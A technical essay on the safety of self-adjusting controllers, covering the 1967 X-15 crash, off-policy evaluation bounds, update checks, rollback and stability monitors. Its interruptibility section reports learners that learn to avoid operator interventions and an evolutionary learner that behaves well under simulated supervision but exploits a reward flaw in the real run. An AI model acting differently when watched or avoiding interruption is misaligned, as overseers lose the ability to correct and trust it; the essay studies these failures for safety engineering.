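The gain could go too high when a large, slow signal, such as a big stick movement, pushed the electronics to their limits. The small, fast oscillation that should have been on top of that signal then disappeared. With nothing coming through the filter, y turned negative and the gain rose past the critical value. The loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the tail surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators could drive them. It then became a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself.

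The second failure had already happened on two flights before the last one. In the case NASA describes in detail, the pilot commanded a modest pitch change and some roll. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value, and the electronics saturated. Because the X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, the pitch axis used all the available control, and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

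Engineers had also seen a version of the first failure in the simulator. Above the atmosphere, an X-15 steered with small rockets called reaction controls. The MH-96 switched them on when its own gain was high, because high gain normally meant thin air. In the simulator, a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to switch the rockets off for a moment. The engineers added a filter and changed the switching logic to keep the rockets on through brief dips in gain, but neither change allowed for a disturbance lasting nearly three minutes.

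### The flight of 15 November 1967

The flight was planned as a climb to 250,000 feet with a full list of experiments. One of them, a moving probe in the right wingtip pod, had never run on a high-altitude flight. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second.

Adams dropped from the B-52 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's electric motor began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system until 10:33:53. The disturbance repeatedly drove the MH-96's gains below the critical level and slowed their recovery. Around 10:32:26 it also disengaged the pitch and roll actuators, which Adams re-engaged within about five seconds.

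The low gains mattered little while there was enough air to steer in, but higher up they disabled the reaction-control rockets. The MH-96 armed the rockets when its average gain rose above 90% of maximum and disarmed them when it fell below 60%. Noise held the gain down, so the rockets were off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere, and the cockpit had no indicator to show this. Thompson and Welsh point out that, by bad luck, the rockets had just come back on each time Adams had a scheduled manoeuvre to perform, so the aircraft responded when Adams tested it.

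Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 Adams rocked the wings for one of the experiments, banked further than planned, and started a slow drift in heading to the right. At 10:33:05, just past the top of the climb, Adams switched to the left-hand stick, which worked the rockets directly. The main attitude display had two modes, and Adams apparently mistook one for the other. Adams's corrections turned the nose further away from the direction of flight. At about 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways and went into a spin, which Adams reported at 10:34:01.

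About ten seconds into the spin, a safety monitor disconnected the yaw signal, which removed the automatic damping of the spin, again with no indication to the pilot. The monitor was meant to detect a failed gyroscope, and it treated any yaw rate above 20 degrees per second as a failure. The gyroscope was working, and the aircraft really was turning that fast. Whoever set the threshold had presumably never expected a real yaw rate that high. A dosing plant could make the same mistake with a rule that rejects any turbidity reading above the highest on record, which would discard the true readings from the worst storm.

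The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a 45-degree dive at about 120,000 feet. It was still high enough to recover, but during the spin the large stick commands and rotation rates had masked the signals that normally reduce the gain, and all three gains had risen to maximum. As the air grew denser, the maximum gain became far too high. At 10:34:37 the pitch loop went into a limit cycle. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds. With the surfaces saturated, Adams had no effective control of pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds later, the aircraft began to break up.

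Nobody lowered the gain or disengaged the system in those 17 seconds, and Adams probably could not have. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, conclude that the accelerations had incapacitated him before the breakup or the impact killed him. A protection that relies on a person noticing the problem and operating a switch would have had to work earlier.

### What the recorders kept

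The MH-96 programme recorded much of what a log of a learning controller should contain. According to NASA, the records included stick positions, the controller's commands, actuator and surface positions, pressures in the reaction-control rockets, and the output of the gain computers. The gain records proved especially valuable because Thompson and Welsh could use them to plot the pitch gain falling below the switching levels and show when the rockets had been armed. From the rocket pressures alone, an investigator would have known that the rockets had not fired but could easily have suspected a valve or the fuel supply.

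The arcing that disturbed the controller also added noise to every channel of data the aircraft was sending to the ground. A fault in shared wiring can therefore damage both the controller and the evidence about it at the same time. At the dosing plant, a logger on the same power supply as the pumps would be exposed in the same way.

The transmitted data lacked some of the most important facts. The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, so the flight controller told Adams that things looked good while the nose was drifting off course. The data also didn't show what the pilot could see, but a cockpit camera had filmed the instruments. According to *The Crash of the X-15A-3*, a history of the accident, searchers found the film cassette in the desert two weeks later. The film showed that the heading display had been working and that Adams had been unaware of the deviation.

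People on the ground had other warnings during the flight. Barshi and colleagues list erratic data from the first minute, altitude and speed that disagreed with the radar, unusually large actuator movements that one ground controller interpreted as a control problem, and the pilot's reports of malfunction lights and lost dampers. The report of a spin came 174 seconds after the first noise. In that time, several people each had part of the evidence, and nobody called off the experiments.

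### Who and what the investigators blamed

Later accounts agree on most of the sequence and disagree about what to blame.

| Account | Evidence | Main cause | Part played by the MH-96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident board, 1968, as told in *The Crash of the X-15A-3* | Cockpit film, among other evidence | Distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo | Absent from both major recommendations |
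| Thompson and Welsh | Recorded flight data and later simulation | A combination of noise, design compromises and the pilot's response | Worked as designed but shares the blame |
| Barshi and colleagues | Transmitted data, gain records and radio transcript | Arcing from an untested experiment, and no clear warning to the pilot | Produced the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft |
| Dydek and colleagues | Radio transcript, published aerodynamic data and simulation | Sudden loss of control-surface effectiveness | Its gains could not cope with the change |

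The board's two major recommendations were to display heading in the control room and to screen X-15 pilots for vertigo. Both address the people involved, and neither would have prevented the controller from switching off its own rockets or reaching maximum gain in a spin.

The most disputed question is whether Adams had vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* calls it the only explanation for Adams missing the drift in heading. Barshi and colleagues call it speculation, and they found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. A misread display, a rising workload and rockets that worked only intermittently can explain his behaviour without vertigo. The cockpit film recorded the instruments, so it cannot show whether Adams felt disoriented.

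The accounts also differ on what started the final oscillation. Thompson and Welsh say that either the system's commands or the pilot's could have started it. Barshi and colleagues attribute it to the MH-96, which had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain. They add that Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he switched to the left-hand stick, but evidently forgot. They think the oscillation would probably never have started if he had disengaged it. The two explanations overlap, since a stick movement could have started the oscillation only because the gain was much too high.

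Orr and colleagues write that the failures and the pilot's decisions led to an "inevitable" loss of control. In the other work, cited as Barshi and colleagues, the same three people judge that the flight was very likely recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. The two statements can both be true only if the point of no return came well after the first warnings. In that case, the first two minutes of data would have been more useful to the crew than anything recorded in the spin.

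### Reproducing the accident in simulation

Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript of the crash. They stated that recorded flight data were unavailable, although Thompson and Welsh had published a plot of the data in 1970. They built a simulated X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 and, 80 seconds into the flight, cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, as the real one had. It then left its planned path near peak altitude, spun, and developed a limit cycle in the gain system.

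The mechanism in the simulation is probably not the one that brought down the real aircraft, although the match is striking. No account based on the flight data mentions an 80% loss of one surface. Those accounts describe low gains and disarmed rockets, but the simulation has no reaction-control rockets. Its only inputs are engine thrust, the two tail surfaces and the rudder. A simple automatic loop that follows a set altitude and speed replaces the pilot, so the simulation cannot reproduce a pilot misreading a display. In the simulation, the wing-rocking was not excessive and the aircraft never recovered from its spin. The real aircraft did recover, and its limit cycle began afterwards.

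Dydek and colleagues present their fault as a sufficient condition that "may have led to the crash". This is a fair description, because two different faults can lead to the same drift and the same spin. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky are also careful in their later paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), where they describe how the controller and the aircraft "might have" interacted to cause the crash.

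### Would a modern adaptive controller have flown safely?

The 2008 paper makes the much bolder claim that, with a modern controller, "all of the 200 flights, without a single exception" would have passed safely and without incident.

The proposed controller adds a correction to a conventional one:

δ = δ_nom + θᵀx + θ_d

Here δ_nom is the conventional command, x holds measurements such as angle of attack and rotation rates, and θ and θ_d are parameters that the controller adjusts in flight. The adjustments depend on the difference between the aircraft's motion and that of a reference model, which calculates how a healthy aircraft would respond. This controller is more like a learning controller than the MH-96 was, because its parameters accumulate information about the aircraft.

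The most important improvement deals with saturation, which was central to the real accident. Suppose the controller commands 10 degrees of tail movement and the damaged surface can supply only 6. The aircraft responds too weakly, and a naive rule would keep raising θ even though no change in θ can fix that. The modern rule calculates how much of the error comes from the missing 4 degrees and leaves that part out of the adjustment. It also caps the parameters.

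In simulation, the same 80% loss cut the right-hand surface's range from 30 degrees either way to 6. The aircraft crashed with the reconstructed MH-96, but with the new controller it completed the flight about as accurately as an undamaged aircraft.

The simulation supports a claim about one fault on one planned flight path, not about 200 flights. Only 65 of the programme's 199 flights used the MH-96, and some of the other incidents were unrelated to steering. *The Crash of the X-15A-3* describes one that no tail controller could have prevented: on Adams's first X-15 flight, a fuel-tank bulkhead ruptured, the engine shut down and Adams made an emergency landing.

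There are reasons to doubt the claim even for the fatal flight. The new controller relies on measured angle of attack and sideslip, and NASA describes the cockpit readings of both as unreliable at high altitude. The simulation left out the behaviour of the rotation-rate sensors, and the paper describes no test with electrical noise in the measurements, although such noise started the trouble on the real flight. The designers tuned the controller only at ten points along the planned path, all far from the conditions of an X-15 flying sideways at 240,000 feet.

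Dydek's 2007 master's thesis behind the paper, *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System and Application*, gives better evidence of where the design fails. Dydek started the simulated aircraft at 60,000 feet and Mach 2.6, introduced a fault during an aggressive manoeuvre, and increased the fault until control failed. The adaptive controller tolerated a much larger loss of effectiveness than its conventional part did alone. For a simplified linear model of the aircraft, a proof covers any loss short of total. That guarantee did not hold in the full nonlinear simulation, where the aircraft failed at some level of damage.

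The adaptive controller had more trouble with delay. When Dydek delayed the signals into and out of the aircraft, the controller made faster and faster corrections to compensate, which typically ended in failure. Dydek advised avoiding high adaptation rates. The same warning applies to a waterworks, where the water responds slowly to a dose.

In 1970, Thompson and Welsh wrote that separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster actuators, would have prevented this failure. They also questioned whether the aircraft had needed an adaptive controller, since fixed-gain X-15s had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. Where one gain is not enough, engineers can set several in advance and switch between them. For a learning controller, the equivalent is choosing among a few frozen, tested policies instead of updating one in service. Thompson and Welsh wanted designers to show that adaptation offered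 a distinct advantage before accepting its complexity. The X-15's pilot ratings support adaptation only in thin air.

### One accident in 65 flights

The flight records establish in unusual detail how the accident happened, from an arcing motor to a lowered gain to disarmed rockets, but they are much weaker evidence of how often adaptive controllers fail. The adaptive X-15 had one fatal accident in 65 flights, a rate of 1.5%. If each flight carried the same independent risk, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04% to 8.3%. The other X-15s made 134 flights without a fatal accident, but the comparison adds little, because an accident equally likely on any of the 199 flights would have had about a one-in-three chance of happening on the adaptive aircraft.

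The 65 flights also don't resemble a random sample. They took place in one experimental aircraft, whose makers had fitted the MH-96 to an existing mechanical control system that made saturation more likely. Thompson and Welsh mention that operational aircraft were also flying with adaptive controllers by 1970, but don't say how many flights they made, so there is no larger total from which to calculate a rate.

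Including near misses improves the estimate somewhat. With the two earlier losses of roll control counted, the saturation problem appeared on three of 65 flights, or 4.6%, with an interval from about 1% to 13%. The interval is still wide, but an engineer could have calculated a rate from the first two cases before anyone died, because the recorders also ran on flights that landed safely.

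## What theory guarantees about logs, update checks and rollback

Sixty-five flights are too few to show how often a self-adjusting controller fails. A mathematical guarantee covers every run that meets its assumptions, so it does not depend on counting accidents. Its value depends on whether a real plant meets those assumptions, and a waterworks often meets them only approximately.

### Judging a new policy from an old policy's log

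Before a new version of the dosing controller controls a pump, off-policy evaluation can estimate how well it will do from episodes that a different policy produced. An episode is a stretch of operation with one total reward. The standard method, importance weighting, gives a logged episode more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it than the policy that did.

Suppose each episode is a single choice between a low dose, which earns 0.5, and a high dose, which earns 1.0. The old policy chose the low dose 80% of the time, and the new one would choose each dose half the time. Ten typical logged episodes contain eight low doses and two high ones. Each low dose gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each high dose 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is (8 × 0.625 × 0.5 + 2 × 2.5 × 1.0)/10 = 0.75, which is what the new policy would earn per episode on average, although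 it has never run.

With several decisions per episode, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

weight = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a on inputs s. The probability of a whole episode also depends on how the plant responds, but that part is the same under both policies and cancels, so the engineer needs no model of the river or the filter. If τ stands for an episode and R(τ) for its total reward, averaging over the old policy's episodes gives

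Σ Pr_old(τ) × [Pr_new(τ) / Pr_old(τ)] × R(τ) = Σ Pr_new(τ) × R(τ)

and the right-hand side is the new policy's expected reward. The denominator is the logged action probability, and without it the calculation cannot start.

The method cannot estimate the effect of an action the old policy never took. If the old policy had always chosen the low dose, the log would contain no high doses to weight up, and the estimate for the new policy would be 0.25 instead of 0.75. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that this error can only make the new policy look worse, provided the total rewards run from 0 to 1. The dosing controller's rewards are negative, so its totals need to be rescaled to that range. Without rescaling, the estimate would omit the penalties from episodes missing from the log, and a policy full of untried actions would look good.

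Long episodes cause a different problem, because the ratios multiply to give each episode's weight. In the extreme case where the ratio is 1.1 at every step, the weight grows to about 13,800 over 100 steps, which is less than two minutes of dosing, and one such episode can outweigh thousands of others. If the old policy splits 50:50 between two actions and the new one 55:45, the ratio is sometimes 1.1 and sometimes 0.9. The average squared weight, which largely determines how many episodes the engineer needs, is then only 2.7 after 100 steps, but about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ after an hour of 3,600 steps. For a controller that decides every five minutes, and so makes only 12 decisions an hour, the average squared weight after an hour is 1.13, so the engineer can easily evaluate a change of policy that would be impractical to evaluate at the faster pace.

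### Refusing an update

Even a sound estimate can be lucky. Thomas and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound that the new policy's true performance will exceed with a chosen confidence. In its simplest form the bound is

Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where n is the number of episodes and δ is the accepted chance of error. Y is the weighted reward of an episode, cut down to a cap c if it is larger, and Ȳ and V are its mean and variance. Cutting down large values can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid and a freak episode can't dominate it. To choose the cap fairly, they use a twentieth of the episodes and calculate the bound from the rest.

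With 10,000 hourly episodes, a mean of 0.70, a variance of 1, a cap of 10 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is 0.70 − 0.027 − 0.009 = 0.664. If the current policy earns 0.65, the update passes. With 1,000 episodes and the other figures unchanged, the bound drops to 0.528 and the update is rejected. Collecting 1,000 episodes takes six weeks, and 10,000 takes almost 14 months.

The cap makes the bound much tighter. Thomas and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley, using 100,000 episodes of only 20 decisions each. The average weighted reward was 0.191, but the largest possible one was about 2.5 billion. A standard lower bound that depends on the largest possible value was −5,831,000, even though the quantity being estimated cannot be negative. The capped bound was 0.154.

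The method still needs a great deal of data. In a simulation of online advertising built from a large company's records, it took 2 million episodes to show that a new policy would raise clicks per episode from 0.0765 to 0.086. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day collects that many in a week or two, but the waterworks, at one episode an hour, would need 228 years. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) rules the method out for robotics for this reason, and *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) says a tight bound can take as many as 10 million episodes.

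A companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), turns the bound into an update rule. The program uses a fifth of the data to search for a promising policy, tests it on the other four fifths, and keeps the old policy unless the bound exceeds the baseline. The split is necessary because a program that tests two policies on the same data and accepts either has two chances of wrongly accepting one. The paper also offers a bound that needs less data, based on resampling, which gave improvements in some trials after as few as 50 episodes. That bound is only approximately valid, although the rate of wrongly accepted policies stayed below 0.6% in the trials, against a permitted 5%.

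Both bounds apply only if the future resembles the past. A bound calculated from the winter's log no longer applies in April, because the river has changed by then.

The guarantee also weakens with each update. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k updates was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total at 5% over a year of daily updates, each test must use δ = 0.05/365, which requires about 2.6 times as much data per test. If the controller updates every second, no realistic amount of data would be enough.

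Engineers can divide such an error budget across a series of tests, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) does. *SGM* (2025) adds the condition that restarting the system must not reset the count of tests. Engineers therefore have to store the count outside the snapshot, because a rollback that restored an earlier count would also restore error budget that had already been used.

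### How long a decline takes to show

Some bad updates will pass any affordable test, so the operator also has to watch for a decline in service. How long that takes depends on the size of the fall compared with the ordinary variation between episodes. Suppose the average reward falls by d standard deviations. The number of episodes needed from each version is

n = 2 (1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% in a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both versions' averages.

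| Fall, in standard deviations | Episodes per version | Time at one episode an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 hours |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 days |
| 0.2 | 310 | 13 days |
| 0.1 | 1,240 | 51 days |
| 0.05 | 4,950 | 206 days |

Thirty days of snapshots are therefore not enough. After a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation, the last good version will usually have been deleted three weeks before the alarm. Even at 51 days, the test misses one such fall in five. Raising its power to 95% takes about 2,170 episodes, or 90 days. Hourly snapshots for 90 days take up 2.6 GB and the log for their replay buffers another 5.5 GB, which the plant can easily store.

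These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the hours were independent. A cloudy hour at a waterworks usually follows another cloudy hour. If the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.5 and halves with each further hour, the plant needs three times as many episodes, which takes about 154 days instead of 51.

The calculation also assumes that each version stays the same while it produces its episodes. A controller that updates every second passes through 4.4 million versions in 51 days, so the test compares averages over long periods. A slow decline can lower both averages, in which case the difference between them understates it. Daily retraining gives each version 24 episodes, enough to reliably detect a fall of about 0.72 standard deviations but not a much smaller one.

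Giving less weight to the parts of an episode where rewards are noisy can shorten the wait, as Greenberg and Mannor (2020) show in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose rewards have a variance of 1 in the first half of each hour and 9 in the second half, when the filter is being washed, and a fault lowers both halves equally. Compared with a plain sum, weighting the first half nine times as heavily reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of 2.8, which cuts the wait from 51 days to about 18. Greenberg and Mannor prove that this kind of weighting is optimal when the noise is normally distributed and the fall is uniform. Their method assumes a fixed policy, so a learning controller would have to pause learning for a while to supply the reference data.

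Daily tests with a 5% false-alarm rate produce about 18 false alarms a year if the tests are independent, and every unnecessary rollback discards sound learning. Greenberg and Mannor resample the reference episodes to find a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate over a whole period at the chosen level.

### Accept or restore

A plant could avoid the wait by checking every update before keeping it. Or's rule does this for neural networks in training. The program makes a trial update and calculates a score y on a small set of examples kept out of training, with lower scores being better. It keeps the update if y is no more than ε above ŷ, a running average of earlier accepted scores. Otherwise it restores the last accepted parameters and optimiser state and leaves ŷ unchanged.

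Or proves that every accepted version satisfies

y ≤ ŷ + ε

The proof takes two lines, because the rule accepts nothing else. It works even if the learner is broken or hostile, since it needs no assumptions about the learner. It does require that the program can restore the old state exactly and that the score is available before the update takes effect.

The second assumption is reasonable for an image classifier but much harder to meet for a controller. An engineer can score a classifier on stored pictures, but stored water readings do not show how the plant would have responded to a different dose. The score has to come from a simulator, from importance weighting or from running the new version on the plant. In the last case, the plant has already given the water the trial doses before the engineer has a score. The theorem limits how bad an accepted version can be but not how much harm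 rejected versions do during their trials.

### When small permitted losses add up

Each update that Or's rule accepts can raise the reference slightly, and the rule then judges the next update against that worse level. Or's analysis allows the score to rise by up to ε per update. The actual worst case is slower, because the reference is a running average that takes in only a fraction α of each new score. It therefore rises by at most αε per update, but there is no limit to the total rise. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, a dosing controller that updates every second could get 86 points worse in a day without the rule refusing any update, even though a good score for this controller is a penalty of about 4 points.

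*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) analyses this problem in general. It divides performance into categories, such as clear water and muddy water for the dosing controller, and compares three reference points. If each update is allowed to lose up to 0.02 in a category relative to the current version, 20 updates can lose 0.40. The average can rise throughout if clear-water performance improves by more than muddy-water performance falls, so a check on the average would accept these updates despite the forgetting.

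If the update check always compares scores with those of the starting version, the total loss in any category can never exceed the tolerance plus twice the measurement error, however many updates it accepts. With a tolerance of 0.02 and measurements accurate to within 0.01, the limit is 0.04, which is the sum of three gaps. The starting version's true score is at most 0.01 above its measured score, the current version's measured score is at most 0.02 below that measured score, and the current version's true score is at most 0.01 below its own measured score. If the reference instead rises to the best level reached so far, later gains are protected in the same way.

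The work concerns language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions, but the proof holds for any source of updates. The testing it requires is heavy for a water plant. One decision takes about 25,000 fresh pass-or-fail tests per category to measure two versions on two categories to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

A fixed reference can also be a problem when the plant changes. As the filter ages, it may become impossible for any policy to match the score achieved with a new filter, and the rule will then block all updates, including those that adapt to the wear. Re-scoring the original snapshot under present conditions would distinguish a decline in the controller from wear in the filter, but because that snapshot is not running, its score has to come from a simulator or the log.

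### When the measured signal is wrong

All these guarantees concern the measured score. If the turbidity sensor is stuck at 0.2, every cut in the dose looks like an improvement, and the rule accepts it. For example, if the dose falls from 4 millilitres a minute to 1 and the true turbidity rises to 0.5, the measured penalty under Liu's first formula is 1, but the true penalty is 23.86.

While the sensor is stuck, the check also blocks the repair. If a proposed update goes back to 4 millilitres, the measured penalty rises from 1 to 4, and the rule restores the bad policy.

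According to Or, the check signal must be one that the learner does not directly optimise. This requirement is too weak for a plant, because the check signal and the learner's objective can be different formulas that use readings from the same faulty instrument. The check needs a separate turbidity meter or a laboratory sample. *SGM* places the evaluator where the learner cannot alter it, which prevents tampering but not errors from a dirty sensor.

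### A monitor that works with any learner

Or's rule judges versions one at a time. Ng and Kim (2004), in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, prove a stronger result about the whole sequence of versions, for a narrower class of plants. They assume a linear plant:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

The plant follows xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ, where x lists how far each quantity is from its target, u is the control action, w is an outside disturbance, and the matrices A and B describe the plant. The controller sets uₜ = Kₜ xₜ, and the learner may propose new gains Kₜ at every step by any method. Substituting for uₜ gives xₜ₊₁ = Dₜ xₜ + wₜ, with Dₜ = A + BKₜ, so every later D multiplies a disturbance that enters now. The system is stable if limited disturbances always produce limited deviations.

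When the learner proposes new gains, the monitor calculates the corresponding D and multiplies it by the matrices of the previous N − 1 steps. The product must shrink every possible deviation by at least a fraction ε. Later proposals may be rejected, which would leave the new gains in place, so the monitor repeats the check for the cases where they stay in use for two steps, three steps and so on up to N. If any check fails, the plant keeps its existing gains.

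In the proof, every block of N steps multiplies the remaining effect of an old disturbance by at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, at most 35% of the effect remains after ten blocks. The combined effect of all past disturbances is therefore bounded by a geometric series with a finite sum. The proof assumes nothing about the learner except that its gains are bounded.

Ng and Kim tested such a monitor on a simulated Boeing 747 whose learner estimated how noisy each sensor was. Because of a subtle bug, an update very occasionally pushed an estimated variance below zero, and the software then returned gains that made the aircraft ignore its sensors. Without the monitor, the aircraft oscillated more and more widely. The monitor rejected the faulty gains, although nobody had designed it to catch that bug.

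The theorem guarantees that deviations stay finite, but the bound in its proof is very loose. It is N(1 + ψ)ᴺ/ε times the largest disturbance, where ψ caps the size of the matrices. For the settings of Ng and Kim's first experiment, this comes to more than 10¹⁵⁹. With the monitor, the simulated deviations in a typical run stayed between about −2 and 4.

The monitor also requires A and B, or a set of matrices that includes the true ones, and a stable controller to start from. The dosing plant has no such model, and its controller is a neural network with 100,000 parameters rather than a gain matrix. A stable controller can also perform badly. For example, a controller that stops dosing altogether is stable if the turbidity settles at a constant but bad level.

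### Why switching can be dangerous

It might seem enough to check that each controller is stable by itself. A small example shows why Ng and Kim multiply the matrices together. Let two controllers give the plant these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

F = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5]  G = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5]

F and G each have both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, so under either controller alone any deviation eventually dies away. If the controllers alternate, starting with G, a deviation of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 2), then (4.25, 1), (2.13, 9) and (19.06, 4.5). G transfers the deviation from the first quantity to the second and F transfers it back, enlarging it each time. The larger eigenvalue of the product FG = [4.25, 1; 1, 0.25] is about 4.49, so the deviation grows by about that factor every two steps. After 20 steps it is more than three million times its original size.

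A single rollback does not have this effect. If the plant has been running with F and an operator switches permanently to G, the deviation may grow briefly, by a factor of at most 2.12, before it dies away. That brief growth could still break a limit on water quality.

The two cases differ in how often the controller changes. If each controller runs for four steps before the switch, deviations still grow by just under 1% per cycle. If each runs for five steps, deviations shrink to 39% of their previous size every cycle. Ng and Kim prove more generally that their monitor accepts all switches among a finite set of stable controllers if the switches are far enough apart in time. With a more extreme pair of matrices, the monitor permitted a switch only about every 140 steps.

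Automatic rollback can cause rapid switching. An alarm restores an old version, the learner relearns the same bad behaviour, and the alarm sounds again. A waiting period after each rollback breaks this cycle. Its length should depend on how fast the plant settles, not on how fast the controller decides. For organic carbon on Liu's pilot, settling took about three hours. The wait should apply only to returning control to the learner, because delaying an emergency switch to the fallback controller would defeat the purpose of the switch.

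### What the learner picks up from interventions

Operators' overrides and the fallback's actions end up in the learner's data. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although the person meant only to protect it from the rain.

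A learner is called safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as though no further interruptions would come. Whether it does so depends on how its update values the next step. Q-learning uses the best available action, whereas Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that the plant actually carried out next.

In the worked step from Liu's method, the reward was −4, the old estimate −400 and the value of the best next action −390. Suppose an operator then steps in and forces the dose to maximum, an action with a value of −450. Q-learning's error is still +9.9, because it uses the value of the best next action whichever action is taken. Sarsa's error is −4 − 0.99 × 450 + 400 = −49.5, so it lowers its estimate for the controller's last action before the operator stepped in. Over time, the controller learns to avoid situations in which people intervene.

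Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it is changed slightly to use an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator imposed. Expected Sarsa, which Liu's first controller used, already averages over its own policy's choices, so the operator's actions should not bias it in this way.

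To tell whether a learner will ignore interruptions, an engineer has to check which next action its update uses. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa another way. Off-policy learners such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, while on-policy learners such as Sarsa learn about the policy they follow. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction doesn't determine how a learner responds to interruptions, because the repaired Sarsa is still on-policy yet ignores them just as Q-learning does.

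Ignoring interventions is not always desirable. In one of Langlois and Everitt's simulated tests, a drink made the agent's later movements erratic. The learners that left their off switch alone also took the drink, because they ignored every difference between the proposed action and the executed action. A log that records both actions makes it possible to treat the two cases differently. If the learner trains on the executed action, it ignores the difference, which suits an operator's override. If it trains on the proposed action, it treats the difference as part of the plant and adapts, which suits a worn pump that delivers half of what the controller asks for.

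The proof for Q-learning has conditions that a plant may not meet. It covers a finite table of situations, not a neural network, and requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some attempted interruptions fail at random, less often as time goes on. A waterworks could not accept such failures in an emergency. But if the fallback takes over in every storm, the controller never gets data on the results of its own doses in muddy water, and no update formula can supply that data.

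Deleting the interrupted episodes does not solve the problem, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it can introduce its own bias. If operators step in whenever a low dose leads to cloudy water, the only low doses left in the records are those that turned out well.

A learner can also adapt to the check. Langlois and Everitt set up a supervisor that first ran each policy in simulation and stopped the real run if the simulated one exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning exploited the flaw both in simulation and in the real run, and the supervisor caught it every time. An evolutionary method, which varies whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward, learned in all 100 training runs to avoid the flaw in simulation and exploit it in the real run.

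## Controlled experiments with rollback, fallback and repair

Researchers run the same learner with and without a measure such as rollback to see whether it helps enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Proofs can't show this for a particular learner. Researchers have run these experiments with simulated robots, web servers and insulin pumps, but only rarely with a physical machine. Most of the experiments test a fallback controller or a repair, and fewer test rollback directly.

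### Returning to the best earlier checkpoint

Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, let a learner train for 30 episodes, froze it for 20 test episodes, and stored its parameters together with the 20 test scores. The program then compared the new scores with those of every earlier checkpoint. It paired each new score with each old one, which makes 400 pairs per checkpoint, and calculated the share that the current policy won:

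ρ = (pairs in which the current score is higher) / 400

For example, if the current policy scored 3 and 5 and an earlier checkpoint scored 4 and 6, the current policy would score higher in one of the four possible pairs (5 against 4), so ρ would be 0.25. If ρ fell below 0.1 for any checkpoint, the program restored the network parameters of the checkpoint with the lowest ρ. The test uses only the order of the scores, so a single unusual episode has little effect.

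Dasagi and colleagues ran their experiments on six standard simulated robots, with a million steps per run. They deliberately provoked instability. In one experiment they doubled the recommended step size. In another they multiplied every setting of the learner by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and used the same altered settings with and without rollback. They tested two learning algorithms, DDPG, which is sensitive to its settings, and TD3, which is steadier.

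With the altered settings, rollback improved DDPG's average reward on five of the six robots but made no significant difference to TD3. This makes sense if rollback mainly helps learners that collapse, since TD3 rarely collapsed.

The rule responds only to large falls in score. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the current average has to be about 1.8 standard deviations below the old one before ρ drops to 0.1. A fall of a tenth of a standard deviation, which the dosing plant would take 51 days to detect, would not trigger it. Small losses can still trigger it together, because the program compares the current policy with every stored checkpoint, not just the last one. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2 worked about equally well over 50 runs each.

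Dasagi and colleagues restored the parameters but not the replay buffer. Keeping the buffer is risky after a sensor fault, but here it held accurate records of failure, which a learner can use. They also chose an optimiser without momentum, so a restore left no stale momentum.

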